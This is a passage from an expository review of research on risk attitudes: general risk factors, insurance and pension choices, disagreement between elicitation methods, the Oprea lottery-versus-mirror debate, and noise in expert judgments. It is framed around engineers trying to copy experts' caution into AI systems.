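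Frey and colleagues found a general factor, which they call R by analogy with g, the general factor of intelligence. Their whole model explained 31 percent of the variance in the 39 measures. R accounted for 61 percent of that, or about 19 percent of the total. The rest came from seven narrower factors, which covered health, financial, recreational, traffic and workplace risks, impulsivity, and choices between lotteries. Similar models explain about 50 percent of the variance in intelligence tests and 62 percent in measures of psychological disorders.

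R, the general factor, is general across topics but not across methods of measurement. It accounted for much of the variance in several questionnaires and several reports of risky activities, but for almost none in the behavioural tasks. Someone with a high R tends to describe herself as a risk-taker and to report more smoking or drug use, but she is hardly more likely than others to pick the risky lottery. When the researchers kept only the 13 measures that fitted best, none of which was a behavioural task, the model explained 53 percent of the variance, half of it through R.

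Six months later, 109 of the participants repeated all the measures. Their two scores on R correlated at 0.85, compared with averages of 0.68 for the questionnaires, 0.65 for the reports of risky activities and 0.46 for the tasks. With so few people, the true correlation for R could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.79 to 0.90, which is still high. Combining many measures removes random error, as it does for averages of behaviour, but Frey and colleagues argue that this only partly explains R's stability. Their lottery factor also combined several tasks, but it was not much more stable than the tasks themselves.

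The narrower factors were substantially less stable than R, and Frey and colleagues suggest that they may partly reflect passing states. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy an expert's attitude to risk, because the general part lasts but is a rather poor guide to any particular kind of risk, while the part that would be a better guide to, for example, financial risk is less likely to be the same in six months. The participants were also young, and the study did not deliberately recruit groups of extreme risk-takers, so older professionals with dangerous jobs might show a different pattern.

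*Beyond money* (Reeck, Mullette-Gillman and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar shift across the field. Researchers first emphasized how risk attitudes differ between domains, and later recognized that there is also a general component.

### Insurance and pension choices

Real contracts are a harder test than questionnaires because people live with the consequences of their choices. Einav and colleagues studied 12,752 US employees of Alcoa, an aluminium producer that introduced new benefits in 2004. The employees chose how much insurance to take for health care, prescription drugs, dental care, short-term disability and long-term disability. They also chose how to invest their contributions to a 401(k), a retirement account run through the employer. The options in each of these six domains differed essentially in how much financial risk they left with the employee. For example, the riskiest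 health plan for families had a deductible of $3,000, the amount a patient pays before the insurance starts to pay. The safest plan had no deductible, and just over half the employees chose it.

People who took more risk than their colleagues in one domain tended to take more in the others. The average correlation across all pairs of domains was between 0.16 and 0.26, depending on the statistical method and on whether it allowed for differences in employees' health. The average conceals a wide range:

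| Pair of choices | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Short-term and long-term disability insurance | 0.77 |
| Health and prescription drug insurance | 0.55 |
| Health and dental insurance | 0.34 |
| Health and short-term disability insurance | 0.29 |
| Health insurance and pension investments | 0.06 |

Even if every employee had a single attitude to risk, their choices in different domains would not necessarily have a correlation of 1. If dental cover were so cheap that only the boldest employee refused it, and disability cover so expensive that only the most cautious bought it, the two choices would be almost uncorrelated. Einav and colleagues therefore looked for other measures of consistency. An employee's choices in the other five domains explained about 23 percent of the variance in health insurance choices, while age, sex, pay and other demographic facts explained 4 percent. They conclude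 that the general component is important. But demographics explain so little that outperforming them is weak evidence, and the 23 percent falls to 8 when prescription drug insurance, the most similar domain, is left out. For pension investments, the other choices explained only 0.4 percent of the variance, a tenth of what demographics did.

The employees picked their insurance on one worksheet during the same enrolment period. This removes outside influences such as a persuasive insurance agent, but it could make people look more consistent than they are if some just ticked the most generous option each time. Pension choices had a different format, which may partly explain why they differ from the insurance choices. They may also differ because "risk" covers several things even when only money is involved. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, note that measures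 of risk aversion explain behaviour outside the laboratory in some studies but not others. Measurement error may be one reason, but they also point to separate attitudes such as prudence, which leads people to save more when their future income is uncertain, and temperance, which makes people reluctant to add another risk to one they can't avoid.

Einav and colleagues also asked how many employees acted as if they had one attitude to risk. For each choice, they worked out the range of risk aversion that would make it the best option. If an employee's six ranges overlapped, a single attitude could explain all six choices. This was true of about 30 percent of employees when the model could scale the apparent size of the losses up or down in each domain, by the same factor for everyone. Without that scaling, the share fell to 5 percent according to the paper's text, or 8 percent according to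 its table. Scaling the losses in the pension domain alone brought it back to 28 percent.

The 5 percent of employees who chose the safest option in all six domains pass automatically, because extreme caution explains all their choices. With the pension left out, 38 percent fitted one attitude across the five kinds of insurance, but 26 percent had bought the most cover every time. But some employees who failed may have had good private reasons. An employee who expects a year of expensive dental work is not inconsistent if she buys full dental cover and a cheap health plan.

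### Same ranking, different level

In a stricter test, Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable Across Contexts?*, examined whether a household is equally risk averse when it chooses deductibles for home and car insurance. They rejected that hypothesis, finding that many households were more cautious about their homes than about their cars. The test assumes that households know how likely they are to make a claim and maximise expected utility, so the hypothesis may have been rejected because one of those assumptions is false. Barseghyan, Molinari and Teitelbaum (2016), in *Inference under stability of risk preferences*, instead assumed that each household's attitude is stable across three kinds of insurance, and used that assumption to narrow down what the attitude could be. They also allowed for models of choice other than expected utility. Because they assumed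 stability, their results are not evidence for it.

This result does not contradict the positive correlations at Alcoa, which concern how people rank in caution relative to one another, not how cautious they are overall. Suppose three households can each pay extra to remove a 5 percent chance of losing $250, an average loss of $12.50. They would pay at most $30, $24 and $18 for their homes, and $19, $16 and $13, respectively, for their cars. The households rank in the same order both times, so the rank correlation is 1. But if the cover costs $20, two of the three buy it for their homes and none buys it for their cars.

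Einav and colleagues studied rankings because they can be compared with fewer assumptions, and they acknowledge that this is a less demanding test. But a system needs a level to act on. If it applied the middle household's $24 limit for home cover to car cover, it would buy cover at $20 that the household would turn down.

A developer could correct for this by measuring the typical level in each domain. The scaling factors for Alcoa's employees make a similar correction. The best-fitting factor was 0.52 for health insurance, as if employees expected to pay about half the bills that the data implied, and 1.49 for dental insurance. The model cannot show whether such gaps come from mistaken beliefs, the way the options were presented or a real difference in taste. A developer might want to copy a real difference in taste but not a mistaken belief.

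Even when the developer knows the typical level of caution in a domain, how much of one person's caution to carry over depends on the correlation between the domains. Given the correlations in the table, an employee who is two standard deviations more cautious than average about health insurance should be about 0.6 standard deviations more cautious than average about short-term disability insurance, but only about 0.1 about her pension. Her health insurance choice adds so little to the pension prediction that the developer might as well use her colleagues' average pension choice. Einav and colleagues similarly advise economists, who often borrow estimates of risk aversion from unrelated settings, to take them from similar contexts instead.

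A person's attitude to risk may not carry over even between similar subjects if the stakes differ. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018), in *Different Contexts, Different Risk Preferences?*, compared households' choices of deductible in three kinds of property insurance with the limits they chose on two kinds of liability insurance. Households' ranking by risk aversion stayed the same across contexts with stakes of the same magnitude, but not across contexts with very different stakes. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this. Correcting for the typical level of risk aversion in each context would not solve the problem, because the ranking changes. Gambles for small sums may therefore not identify which medics are most cautious when a patient's life is at risk.

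## Do different ways of measuring attitude to risk agree?

An engineer who wants to copy an expert's attitude to risk first has to choose how to measure it. The choice matters because different methods can rank people differently. The general factor that Frey and colleagues found ran through questionnaires but was almost absent from lottery tasks, so a surgeon might come out as bold on one and cautious on the other. Dutch pension funds face the same choice on a large scale. Goossens, Knoef and colleagues (2022) report in *The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample* that the law would soon require the funds to measure their members' attitudes to risk and use the results when investing the members' money.

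### How the methods work

Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues sort the methods into three categories in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. In propensity measures, or self-ratings, people rate how willing they are to take risks in general or in one part of life, as in the German survey question with a scale from 0 to 10. In frequency measures, people report how often they do risky things, such as how many times they had an alcoholic drink in the past seven days. In behavioural measures, people do a task, often with real money at stake, and researchers infer their attitude from their choices.

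Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave 198 students in Innsbruck four widely used behavioural tasks. They set the payoffs so that someone indifferent to risk would earn about €12 on average from each task.

Two of the tasks were price lists, in which a participant picks one of two options in each row of a table. In one list, the first option was always the same lottery, an even chance of €15 or €5. The other option was a sure amount that rose from €5 in the top row to €15 in the bottom row. A student who switched from the lottery to the sure amount at €8.75 had a certainty equivalent between €7.50 and €8.75.

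The other list offered a choice in each row between a bold lottery, which paid €19.25 or €0.50, and a mild one, which paid €10 or €8. The prizes stayed the same, but the chance of winning the larger prize in each lottery rose from 10 percent in the top row to 100 percent in the bottom row. Most people start with the mild lottery and change to the bold one as the odds improve. The earlier they change, the more willing they are to take risks.

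The students also chose one lottery from a menu of six, each with two equally likely prizes. The safest paid €9 either way. The next four paid €7.50 or €12, €6 or €15, €4.50 or €18, and €3 or €21, and the riskiest paid €24 or nothing. The average payoff rose from €9 for the safest lottery to €12 for the last two, so only someone who doesn't mind risk would choose the riskiest.

In the "bomb" task, a student saw 100 boxes worth €0.50 each, one of which hid a bomb. The computer collected a box every second until the student pressed a button to stop, and only then revealed where the bomb was. If it was in a collected box, the student earned nothing. Stopping at 40 boxes therefore gave a 60 percent chance of €20.

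The balloon task, which psychologists often use, has a similar structure. Each pump inflates a simulated balloon and adds a little money, but if the balloon bursts, the participant loses the money from that balloon. The score is the average number of pumps. Participants usually aren't told how soon the balloons tend to burst, so the score depends on their guesses as well as their attitude to risk.

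If people followed the standard economic account, one number, r, would determine what they did in all of these tasks. With the utility function x^(1−r) introduced earlier, it is best to stop the bomb task after 100 × (1 − r)/(2 − r) boxes. The table compares a person who is indifferent to risk with one who has the square-root curve.

| Task | Indifferent to risk (r = 0) | Square-root curve (r = 0.5) |
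|---|---|---|
| Lottery or sure amount | Takes the sure amount from €10 or €11.25 | Takes the sure amount from €10 |
| Mild or bold lottery | Changes to the bold one at a 50% chance | Changes at a 70% chance |
| Menu of six lotteries | €3 or €21, or €0 or €24 | €4.50 or €18 |
| Bomb task | 50 boxes | 33 boxes |

If a student stops at 33 boxes but then picks the lottery that pays €24 or nothing, no single r explains both choices. The tasks are also coarse. The list of sure amounts barely distinguishes the two people in the table, although one values a coin toss for €20 or nothing at €10 and the other values it at €5.

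### The risk elicitation puzzle

In 2017 Pedroni and colleagues used six behavioural methods to measure the same people's attitudes to risk, and found that people took substantially more risk in some than in others. They called this the "risk elicitation puzzle". As Holzmeister and Stefan recount, the variation remained after the researchers allowed for measurement error and for people's skill with numbers. A different theory of choice did not remove it either. From one task to the next, people did not consistently follow expected utility or its best-known rival, prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than gains and people misjudge the weight of probabilities. Across the studies that Holzmeister and Stefan reviewed, about 90 correlations between pairs of methods ranged from −0.33 to 0.86.

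Their own students' choices in the four tasks had correlations of 0.22 to 0.37, so students who took more risk in one task had only a slight tendency to take more in the others. About 28 percent of the students seemed cautious in some tasks and eager for risk in at least one other.

Holzmeister and Stefan also used a measure that does not depend on rankings. Every choice is compatible with a range of values of r, so they checked whether the ranges from two tasks overlapped. Four tasks make six pairs, so a perfectly consistent person would have six overlaps. The students averaged 2.8, while simulated participants who chose at random averaged 1.3. They then created 10,000 artificial participants by drawing each task's answer separately from the students' real answers, which broke any link between one person's choices. The artificial data looked much like the real data. So knowing a student's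 choice in one task would do little to help predict their choice in another, beyond what could be predicted from how students in general chose.

The average level of caution also depended on the task. The estimate of r for the whole group was 0.39 from the menu of six lotteries, 0.60 from the list of mild and bold lotteries, 0.63 from the bomb task and 0.84 from the list of sure amounts. How much this difference matters depends on the gamble. For an even chance of €15 or €5, an r of 0.39 gives a certainty equivalent of about €9.50 and an r of 0.84 gives about €8.90. For an even chance of €20 or nothing, they give about €6.50 and €0.30. A system given the r from the list of sure amounts would turn down almost any gamble with a chance of winning nothing.

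The students seem to have known that they were taking different amounts of risk. After each task they rated how risky their choice was from 1 to 7, and on average they gave higher ratings for the tasks in which they had taken more risk. Neither skill with numbers nor understanding of the tasks predicted how consistent a student was. Holzmeister and Stefan therefore doubt that "inconsistent" is the right word. People may not have a single attitude to risk that every method measures, and may deliberately take more risk in one kind of task than in another.

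But rating a choice as risky is different from noticing that it conflicts with an earlier one. A student who lets the bomb task run too long by mistake can still see that 60 boxes is a lot. The students rated each choice separately, and the questionnaire did not ask whether their choices were consistent. Holzmeister and Stefan cite another experiment in which only about 13 percent of participants changed a decision when given the chance, so people apparently stand by most of their choices. If a surgeon stood by conflicting choices, the engineer would have several sincere answers and no obvious way to pick one.

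### Hundreds of measures compared

Experiments like these compare a few methods in a few hundred people. Bagaïni and colleagues instead collected data from 33 long-running surveys and studies that had asked the same people the same questions more than once. They used 358 measures of risk-taking from 579,114 respondents to analyze stability over time, and 356 measures from 460,333 respondents to examine how well different measures agreed.

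They began with 74,264 test-retest correlations and fitted a model that separates random error from real change. Let R be a measure's reliability, c the share of the reliable differences between people that can change, and s the correlation of that changing part from one year to the next. The test-retest correlation after t years is then

R × (1 − c + c × s^t)

With no time between the tests, s^t is 1 and the correlation is R. With more years between them, the correlation falls toward R × (1 − c), the part that lasts.

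Average reliability was 0.61 for self-ratings, 0.60 for frequency measures and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. By these estimates, three-quarters of the differences between people's scores on a typical task are random error. Combining more items generally made measures more reliable. Most tasks combined several choices and most self-ratings consisted of one question, but the tasks were still less reliable.

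The average for frequency measures combines very different reliabilities, such as 0.91 for smoking and only 0.18 for unethical acts. Smoking is easy to report and hard to give up, so its high reliability may reflect addiction more than a stable attitude. Bagaïni and colleagues add that counts of risky acts depend on opportunity, since people who own a car have more chances to drive dangerously. The reliability of self-ratings varied less, from 0.52 for risks at work to 0.66 for recreational risks, and that of tasks ranged from 0.21 for insurance to 0.33 for investment.

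Test-retest correlations fell over time for self-ratings and frequency measures, but less noticeably for tasks. The smaller drop could reflect the tasks' lower reliability, so it doesn't show that they capture something more lasting. Suppose that, for both kinds of measure, half of the reliable part can change (c) and that half has a year-to-year stability of 0.9 (s). A self-rating with a reliability of 0.61 would then have a test-retest correlation of 0.49 after five years and 0.34 after 20. A task with a reliability of 0.25 would have correlations of 0.20 and 0.14. Both fall by the same proportion, but the task's correlation falls by fewer points because it starts lower. The five-year figures are close to Mata and colleagues' estimates, but the values of c and s are only examples.

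Self-ratings were somewhat less stable than the Big Five personality traits. They were most stable in middle age, which helps when measuring experienced professionals. Behavioural tasks were less stable than every other psychological measure in the comparison, including measures of emotion, and their stability did not vary noticeably with age.

The researchers also calculated 65,432 correlations between different measures, which averaged 0.17. Self-ratings correlated with one another at an average of 0.41, frequency measures at 0.21 and behavioural tasks at 0.20. Measures from different categories correlated at an average of about 0.1 or lower. By the earlier rule for individual forecasts, at a correlation of 0.1, an expert who rates herself two standard deviations more cautious than average should be only 0.2 standard deviations more cautious in a lottery task.

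Bagaïni and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. A laboratory task is so tightly structured that people's usual tendencies may have little effect on what they do, and its results may partly reflect skill with numbers. When people rate themselves, they can draw on many remembered occasions, much like Epstein's averages of behaviour. The self-ratings also covered nine areas of life, including health, driving and social risks, while nearly all the tasks concerned money. However, an additional analysis that treated all the tasks as a single financial domain gave similar results.

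### How much of the disagreement is noise?

The methods may measure the same trait and appear to disagree only because each measures it imprecisely. Random error pulls correlations toward zero, an effect called attenuation. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, therefore treats the correlations in his experiment as lower bounds, citing Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019).

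If the reliability of both measures is known, a simple formula removes the effect. Treat each score as the sum of a true value and an error, and suppose that the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values. Errors then add to the variance of the scores but not to their covariance. The observed correlation equals the correlation between the true values multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Dividing by that square root gives the correlation that error-free measures would have:

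corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If two behavioural tasks measured exactly the same thing but each had a reliability of 0.25, they would correlate at only √(0.25 × 0.25), or 0.25. The observed average is 0.20, so the corrected correlation is 0.20/0.25, or 0.80. For a task and a self-rating, the corrected correlation is 0.10/√(0.61 × 0.25), or 0.26. The table applies the formula to every combination, using an observed correlation of 0.10 for all pairs from different categories.

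| Pair of measures | Observed correlation | Highest possible with this much error | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two behavioural tasks | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Two self-ratings | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Two frequency measures | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Task and self-rating | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Task and frequency measure | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Self-rating and frequency measure | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

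Noise can therefore explain most of the disagreement among tasks, but not most of the disagreement between tasks and self-ratings. It explains even less of the gap between people's stated willingness to take risks and how often they report taking them, because both kinds of measure are fairly reliable.

These figures are only illustrative, because they combine averages from many measures, subjects and groups of people. The figure for two tasks is especially uncertain. The reliability of tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.34. At 0.34 the corrected correlation would be 0.59, and at 0.17 it would be above 1, which is impossible. Over the same range, the figure for a task and a self-rating varies much less, from 0.22 to 0.31. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If people are tired or distracted on the day they do two tasks, the errors will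 be related, and the correction will make the tasks seem to agree better than they do.

Some pairs of measures agree much better than others, and Bagaïni and colleagues calculated how much of that variation different factors explain. Whether the two measures concerned the same area of life explained 11.2 percent, whether they belonged to the same category explained 7.5 percent, and reliability explained less than 1 percent. They take this as a sign that poor reliability is not the main reason for the lack of agreement, but a factor can lower every correlation without explaining why some are lower than others. If every task had a reliability of exactly 0.25, reliability would explain none of the differences between their correlations but would still cut each one to a quarter of its true size.

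An engineer can reduce noise by giving an expert more tasks, but the average result may still correlate only weakly with the expert's own rating of her willingness to take risks. Suppose that any two tasks correlate at 0.20, and each correlates at 0.10 with the self-rating. The average of ten tasks would be a decent measure of what the tasks have in common, with a reliability of about 0.71 by the Spearman-Brown formula. If each task has a variance of 1, this average has a variance of 0.20 + 0.80/10, or 0.28, so its correlation with the self-rating is 0.10/√0.28, or 0.19. Even with an unlimited number of tasks, the correlation would be only 0.22.

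Tasks may also have less in common than a corrected correlation of 0.80 implies. Frey and colleagues gained little stability by combining several tasks, and the variation that Pedroni and colleagues found was not just measurement error.

### Are people choosing at random?

Goossens and colleagues make the argument from noise more bluntly. They surveyed 1,601 members, with an average age of 59, of a Dutch pension fund for construction workers. The survey did not pay them according to their answers, but it told them that their choices would help make their pension better and more personal.

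In the first method, members chose from four pensions, each of which would pay one amount if things went better than expected and another if they went worse. In the second, they made five choices between two pensions, and each answer determined the next pair. They first chose between a pension that would pay €2,380 or €2,080 a month and one that would pay €3,270 or €2,050. In the third, they divided €10,000 between a payment in one year and a larger payment five or ten years after that.

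The menu and the series of choices had a rank correlation of 0.46. Neither was detectably correlated with the division of money over time (0.01 in both cases). The median r was 3.1 on the menu, 5.6 in the series and 0.2 for the division of money. Even so, the typical member felt sure of their answers to all three.

The researchers then simulated 10,000 members whose attitudes they knew. They scored each member from 0 to 2 by counting how many of the other two methods matched the range of r from the menu. Simulated members averaged 1.97 when they all followed their own attitude, about 0.9 when half of them answered at random in each method, and 0.49 when they all did. The real members averaged 0.63. On a different measure, based on how much people's ranks changed between methods, the simulation with half the members answering at random matched the real data almost exactly. Goossens and colleagues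 conclude that at least half the real members may have been choosing at random, perhaps because they were confused or did not know what they preferred.

Random answers could produce such results, but the match does not show that people answered at random. Suppose half the people answered each method at random. Even if chance decided who did so each time, about a quarter would still answer any two methods seriously, so every pair of methods should show some agreement. Instead, the members' answers on two methods agreed moderately with each other and not at all with their answers on the third. Leaving out members who finished in less than three and a half minutes, who were the most likely to have clicked carelessly, made almost no difference.

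The third method may measure something other than attitude to risk, because its payments are certain. Economists infer r from it because, in theory, the same utility curve that makes people cautious about gambles should also make them spread money evenly over time. If people don't use the same curve for both, a correlation near zero is stronger evidence against the theory than it is of members answering carelessly.

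### Lotteries without risk

Oprea questioned whether lottery choices reflect attitude to risk at all. He showed people sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 with $25 each and 10 with nothing. In a lottery, the computer opened one box at random and paid out what was inside. In what he calls a deterministic mirror, the computer added up the contents of all the boxes and divided by 100, so the example set paid exactly $22.50. Participants used price lists to say how much each set was worth to them.

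A mirror contains no risk, so it has one correct value and any other answer loses money. In lotteries, Oprea found the pattern that inspired prospect theory. People valued a small chance of winning at more than its average payoff and a large chance at less, and they did the reverse with losses. But they made almost the same errors with mirrors, where the pattern was 97 percent as strong on average. People who strayed far from the average payoff in lotteries also tended to stray far in mirrors, with a correlation of 0.68. When Oprea averaged each person's errors, counting those in the direction prospect theory predicts as positive and the rest as negative, the correlation was 0.62. Only 14 percent of participants showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors.

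Oprea concludes that these patterns arise largely because lotteries are hard to value properly and people take shortcuts. This could also explain why methods disagree, since a shortcut that suits one format may not suit another. In another version of the experiment, participants stated a value directly instead of working through a price list. This change affected their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did, and it affected lotteries and mirrors alike.

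If he is right, a person's lottery score can be consistent without measuring their attitude to risk. An engineer who copied a medic's score into an AI system would be copying the medic's way of simplifying sums, which is unnecessary in a system that can do the sums.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data and reached a different conclusion, which Simonsohn summarised on the blog Data Colada. Three-quarters of the participants had made at least one mistake on questions about how lotteries and mirrors paid. Among those who made none, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. About 21 percent of participants also gave answers that made no sense, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance of it, compared with about 3 percent in earlier studies.

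Careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. A 10 percent chance of $25 has an average payoff of $2.50, near the bottom of a price list that runs from $0 to $25. Someone who picks a row at random will value it at $12.50 on average and appear to love risk. The same person will also value a 90 percent chance of $25 at $12.50 on average, well below its average payoff of $22.50, and appear to avoid risk. People who are careless with lotteries are likely to be careless with mirrors too, so their errors in the two will be correlated.

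Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that mistakes fell by more than half as people worked through the questions. Excluding everyone who made even one mistake therefore discards many people who understood the task by the time it started. Even after this exclusion, participants still made errors with mirrors on average in the direction prospect theory predicts, and errors in lotteries and mirrors were still strongly correlated. He thinks the critics' result depends on using the median, and he denies having claimed that people treat lotteries and mirrors identically.

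*“Complexity” 2* (Simonsohn, 2025) addresses Oprea's objections to the median. Random answers distort the mean more than the median, so finding the pattern in the mean is weak evidence against the charge of carelessness. Oprea's point about learning is stronger, but 12.4 percent of the participants who made no mistakes on the questions still gave nonsensical valuations, a larger share than in the full sample of any of the earlier studies.

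Simpler experiments, in which people choose between two options, might settle the matter because there is no scale on which random answers would average out near the middle. The results so far conflict. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries, but Wu ran his own experiment and found large differences.

The newest evidence favours the critics, at least for caution about small gambles. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which more than 4,000 people made over 74,000 decisions, some with risk and some in similar tasks without it. The researchers looked at caution about small stakes and at the common ratio effect. Someone shows that effect if she prefers a sure $3 to an 80 percent chance of $4, but prefers a 20 percent chance of $4 to a 25 percent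 chance of $3, although both chances have just been divided by four. Both patterns were robust in the risky tasks. In the riskless tasks, they became much weaker when the researchers emphasised that there was no risk or counted only the tasks that people had understood.

This suggests that lottery choices contain a real response to risk, but not that they are free of error. Bernheim and colleagues found that checking people's understanding missed a substantial share of the bad choices in the riskless tasks, where mistakes are easy to identify. The same is probably true of lottery choices, which no one can mark right or wrong.

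Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can show similar patterns with and without risk but disputes what this implies. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who created prospect theory, derived the patterns from general features of perception, such as our sensitivity to changes rather than absolute levels, and never presented them as rational or unique to risk. For Wakker, complexity helps explain why people overweight small probabilities and dislike losses, but is not an alternative to those tendencies. Part of the disagreement is over the word "preference", which Oprea reserves for what is truly in a person's interest, while most economists use it for whatever a person's choices reveal.

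An engineer has to decide which of the two to copy. Wakker mentions his earlier work with Bleichrodt and Pinto, which starts from people's actual choices and removes the effects of loss aversion and misjudged probabilities, to get closer to what they would want on reflection. The engineer could correct an expert's lottery choices in the same way before putting them into a system. But every such correction relies on a theory of which choices are mistakes. If a medic really does think a loss matters more than an equal gain, the correction would remove part of her judgment.

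## Are experts more consistent than other people?

Most people in the studies described so far were students, employees or members of the public. A medic who has made thousands of triage decisions might be more consistent, and the plan to copy experts relies on this. Experts can be consistent in one sense but not another. Repeatability is how often an expert reaches the same judgment when she sees the same case again, and reproducibility is how often two experts reach the same judgment on the same case. Neither shows whether an expert's score on a trait measure predicts her decisions at work. Copying one medic's individual level of caution requires high repeatability and some disagreement between medics.

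### Judging the same case twice

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners about seven months after an earlier test. Each examiner compared 25 pairs of prints from the earlier test without being told they were repeats. The examiners repeated 89 percent of their match decisions and 90 percent of their non-match decisions. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive", and the changes were concentrated in borderline pairs.

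Pathologists were less consistent on a harder task. In *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) had 118 pathologists read the same slides of skin growths twice, at least eight months apart. The researchers sorted the diagnoses into five classes, from harmless moles to thicker invasive melanomas. Pathologists repeated about two-thirds of their diagnoses overall. The rate was 77 percent in the mildest class and 83 percent in the most serious, but only 35 percent in the second mildest. The overall rate would be higher in ordinary practice, because the slides included far more difficult cases than pathologists normally see. The difficult classes still matter, because they call for different amounts of surgery.

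*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) cites similar results. When software developers estimated the time needed for the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71 percent on average. When pathologists rated the severity of biopsy results twice, the correlation between their ratings was 0.61.

An explicit rule can make experts' judgments much more repeatable. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026) describes courses that taught pathologists a rule for estimating what share of a tumour's cells carry a certain protein. Doctors use this estimate to choose a treatment, with cutoffs at 1 and 50 percent. When participants rescored 15 of the cases the next day, 96 percent of their readings fell on the same side of the 1 percent cutoff as before, and 91 percent on the same side of the 50 percent cutoff. One night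 is a short gap, and the company that ran the courses wrote the paper. Even if the gain is real, it comes from the rule, so it doesn't help an engineer looking for traits.

None of these tests measures a trait directly. A pathologist could change many of her borderline diagnoses from one reading to the next and still lean toward diagnosing cancer both times. Researchers can detect such a tendency only by comparing her with colleagues over many cases.

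### Different experts, same case

Kahneman and colleagues use "noise" to mean chance variation in judgments that should be the same, and they measure it with a "noise audit." In two financial companies, managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 professionals in one company and 50 in the other put a dollar value on each case. For every pair of professionals, the researchers calculated the difference between their values as a percentage of the pair's average. Values of $600 and $1,000, for example, differ by 50 percent.

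Executives expected professionals at the two companies to differ by 5 to 10 percent, but the average differences were 48 percent at one and 60 percent at the other. Experience did not seem to help, since professionals with at least five years on the job differed by 46 and 62 percent. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later wrote a book, also called *Noise*, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the book's figures for an insurance company, where the median difference was 55 percent between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43 percent between adjusters settling the same claim.

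A noise audit doesn't reveal why two people differ. One may always set higher prices, which would be a trait of sorts. They may disagree only about certain kinds of client, or one may have had a bad morning. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) came closer to separating these possibilities in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, which analysed the sentences that 208 US federal judges gave in the same 16 hypothetical cases of bank robbery and fraud. The cases differed in facts such as the offender's age and criminal record.

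| Source of variation in prison terms | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Facts of the case | 45% |
| Judge's general severity | 21% |
| Judge's response to particular facts | 23% |
| Everything else, including chance | 11% |

Some judges were harsher than others overall. Judges also differed in which facts they took most seriously, and half of that variation came from how they treated robbery compared with fraud. Some were harder on robbers and others on fraudsters, a pattern that resembles the behavioural signatures Mischel and Shoda found in children. However, some of the 23 percent must be chance, because no judge sentenced the same case twice.

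Based on the published variances, a judge's severity relative to other judges had a correlation of about 0.35 between one case and another. That is well above the 0.14 that Newcomb found for boys at camp. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a judge's average over all 16 cases would have a reliability of about 0.90. Severity therefore looks like a trait that an engineer could measure, at least within one kind of work. But the judges answered everything in a single interview, so the study can't show whether a harsh judge is still harsh a year later.

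Real sentences also differ between judges. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* covers 873 judges who sentenced 301,326 defendants from 2016 to 2020. In half of the 159 courthouses that TRAC compared, judges' median prison terms differed by 16 months or more. The judges did not hear identical cases, so differences between defendants may explain some of the gap.

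Long experience does not guarantee agreement in medicine either. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, asked eight pathologists, with a median of 34 years' experience, to review the same slides of 792 suspicious skin growths. All eight agreed on 54 percent of the growths, and at least five agreed on 91 percent. They all agreed on only 10 of the 73 melanomas that had not yet become invasive. The share of slides that a pathologist called invasive melanoma ranged from 19 to 29 percent. Differences that large over so many slides suggest that each pathologist has a personal threshold for that diagnosis.

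Kahneman and colleagues think experts agree closely only when they have practised for years with quick and clear feedback, as chess players and drivers do. Most professionals don't get such feedback. In battlefield triage, where there is often no single right choice, a medic can rarely tell from the outcome whether she was too cautious. So experience is least likely to make experts agree on decisions where their traits matter most.

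### Do measured traits show up at work?

A few studies have compared doctors' attitudes to risk with their treatment decisions. Steven Pearson and colleagues reported in 1995 that emergency physicians who scored as risk-takers on a questionnaire admitted a smaller share of patients with chest pain than those who scored as cautious. Engineers need this kind of link between a measured trait and actual decisions, but the study used a questionnaire and covered one type of decision. Given how poorly questionnaires and lotteries agree, a lottery score might not have predicted admissions.

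Experiments with finance professionals give little reason to think that expertise removes the usual biases in choices about risk. In 2005 Michael Haigh and John List compared professional traders in Chicago with students. Both groups bet less on a favourable gamble when they saw the results more often, and the effect was larger among the traders. In 2015 Alain Cohn and colleagues found that finance professionals took less risk in an investment task after reading about a market crash than after reading about a boom. This suggests that a professional's score on such a task partly reflects a temporary state, not just a stable trait.

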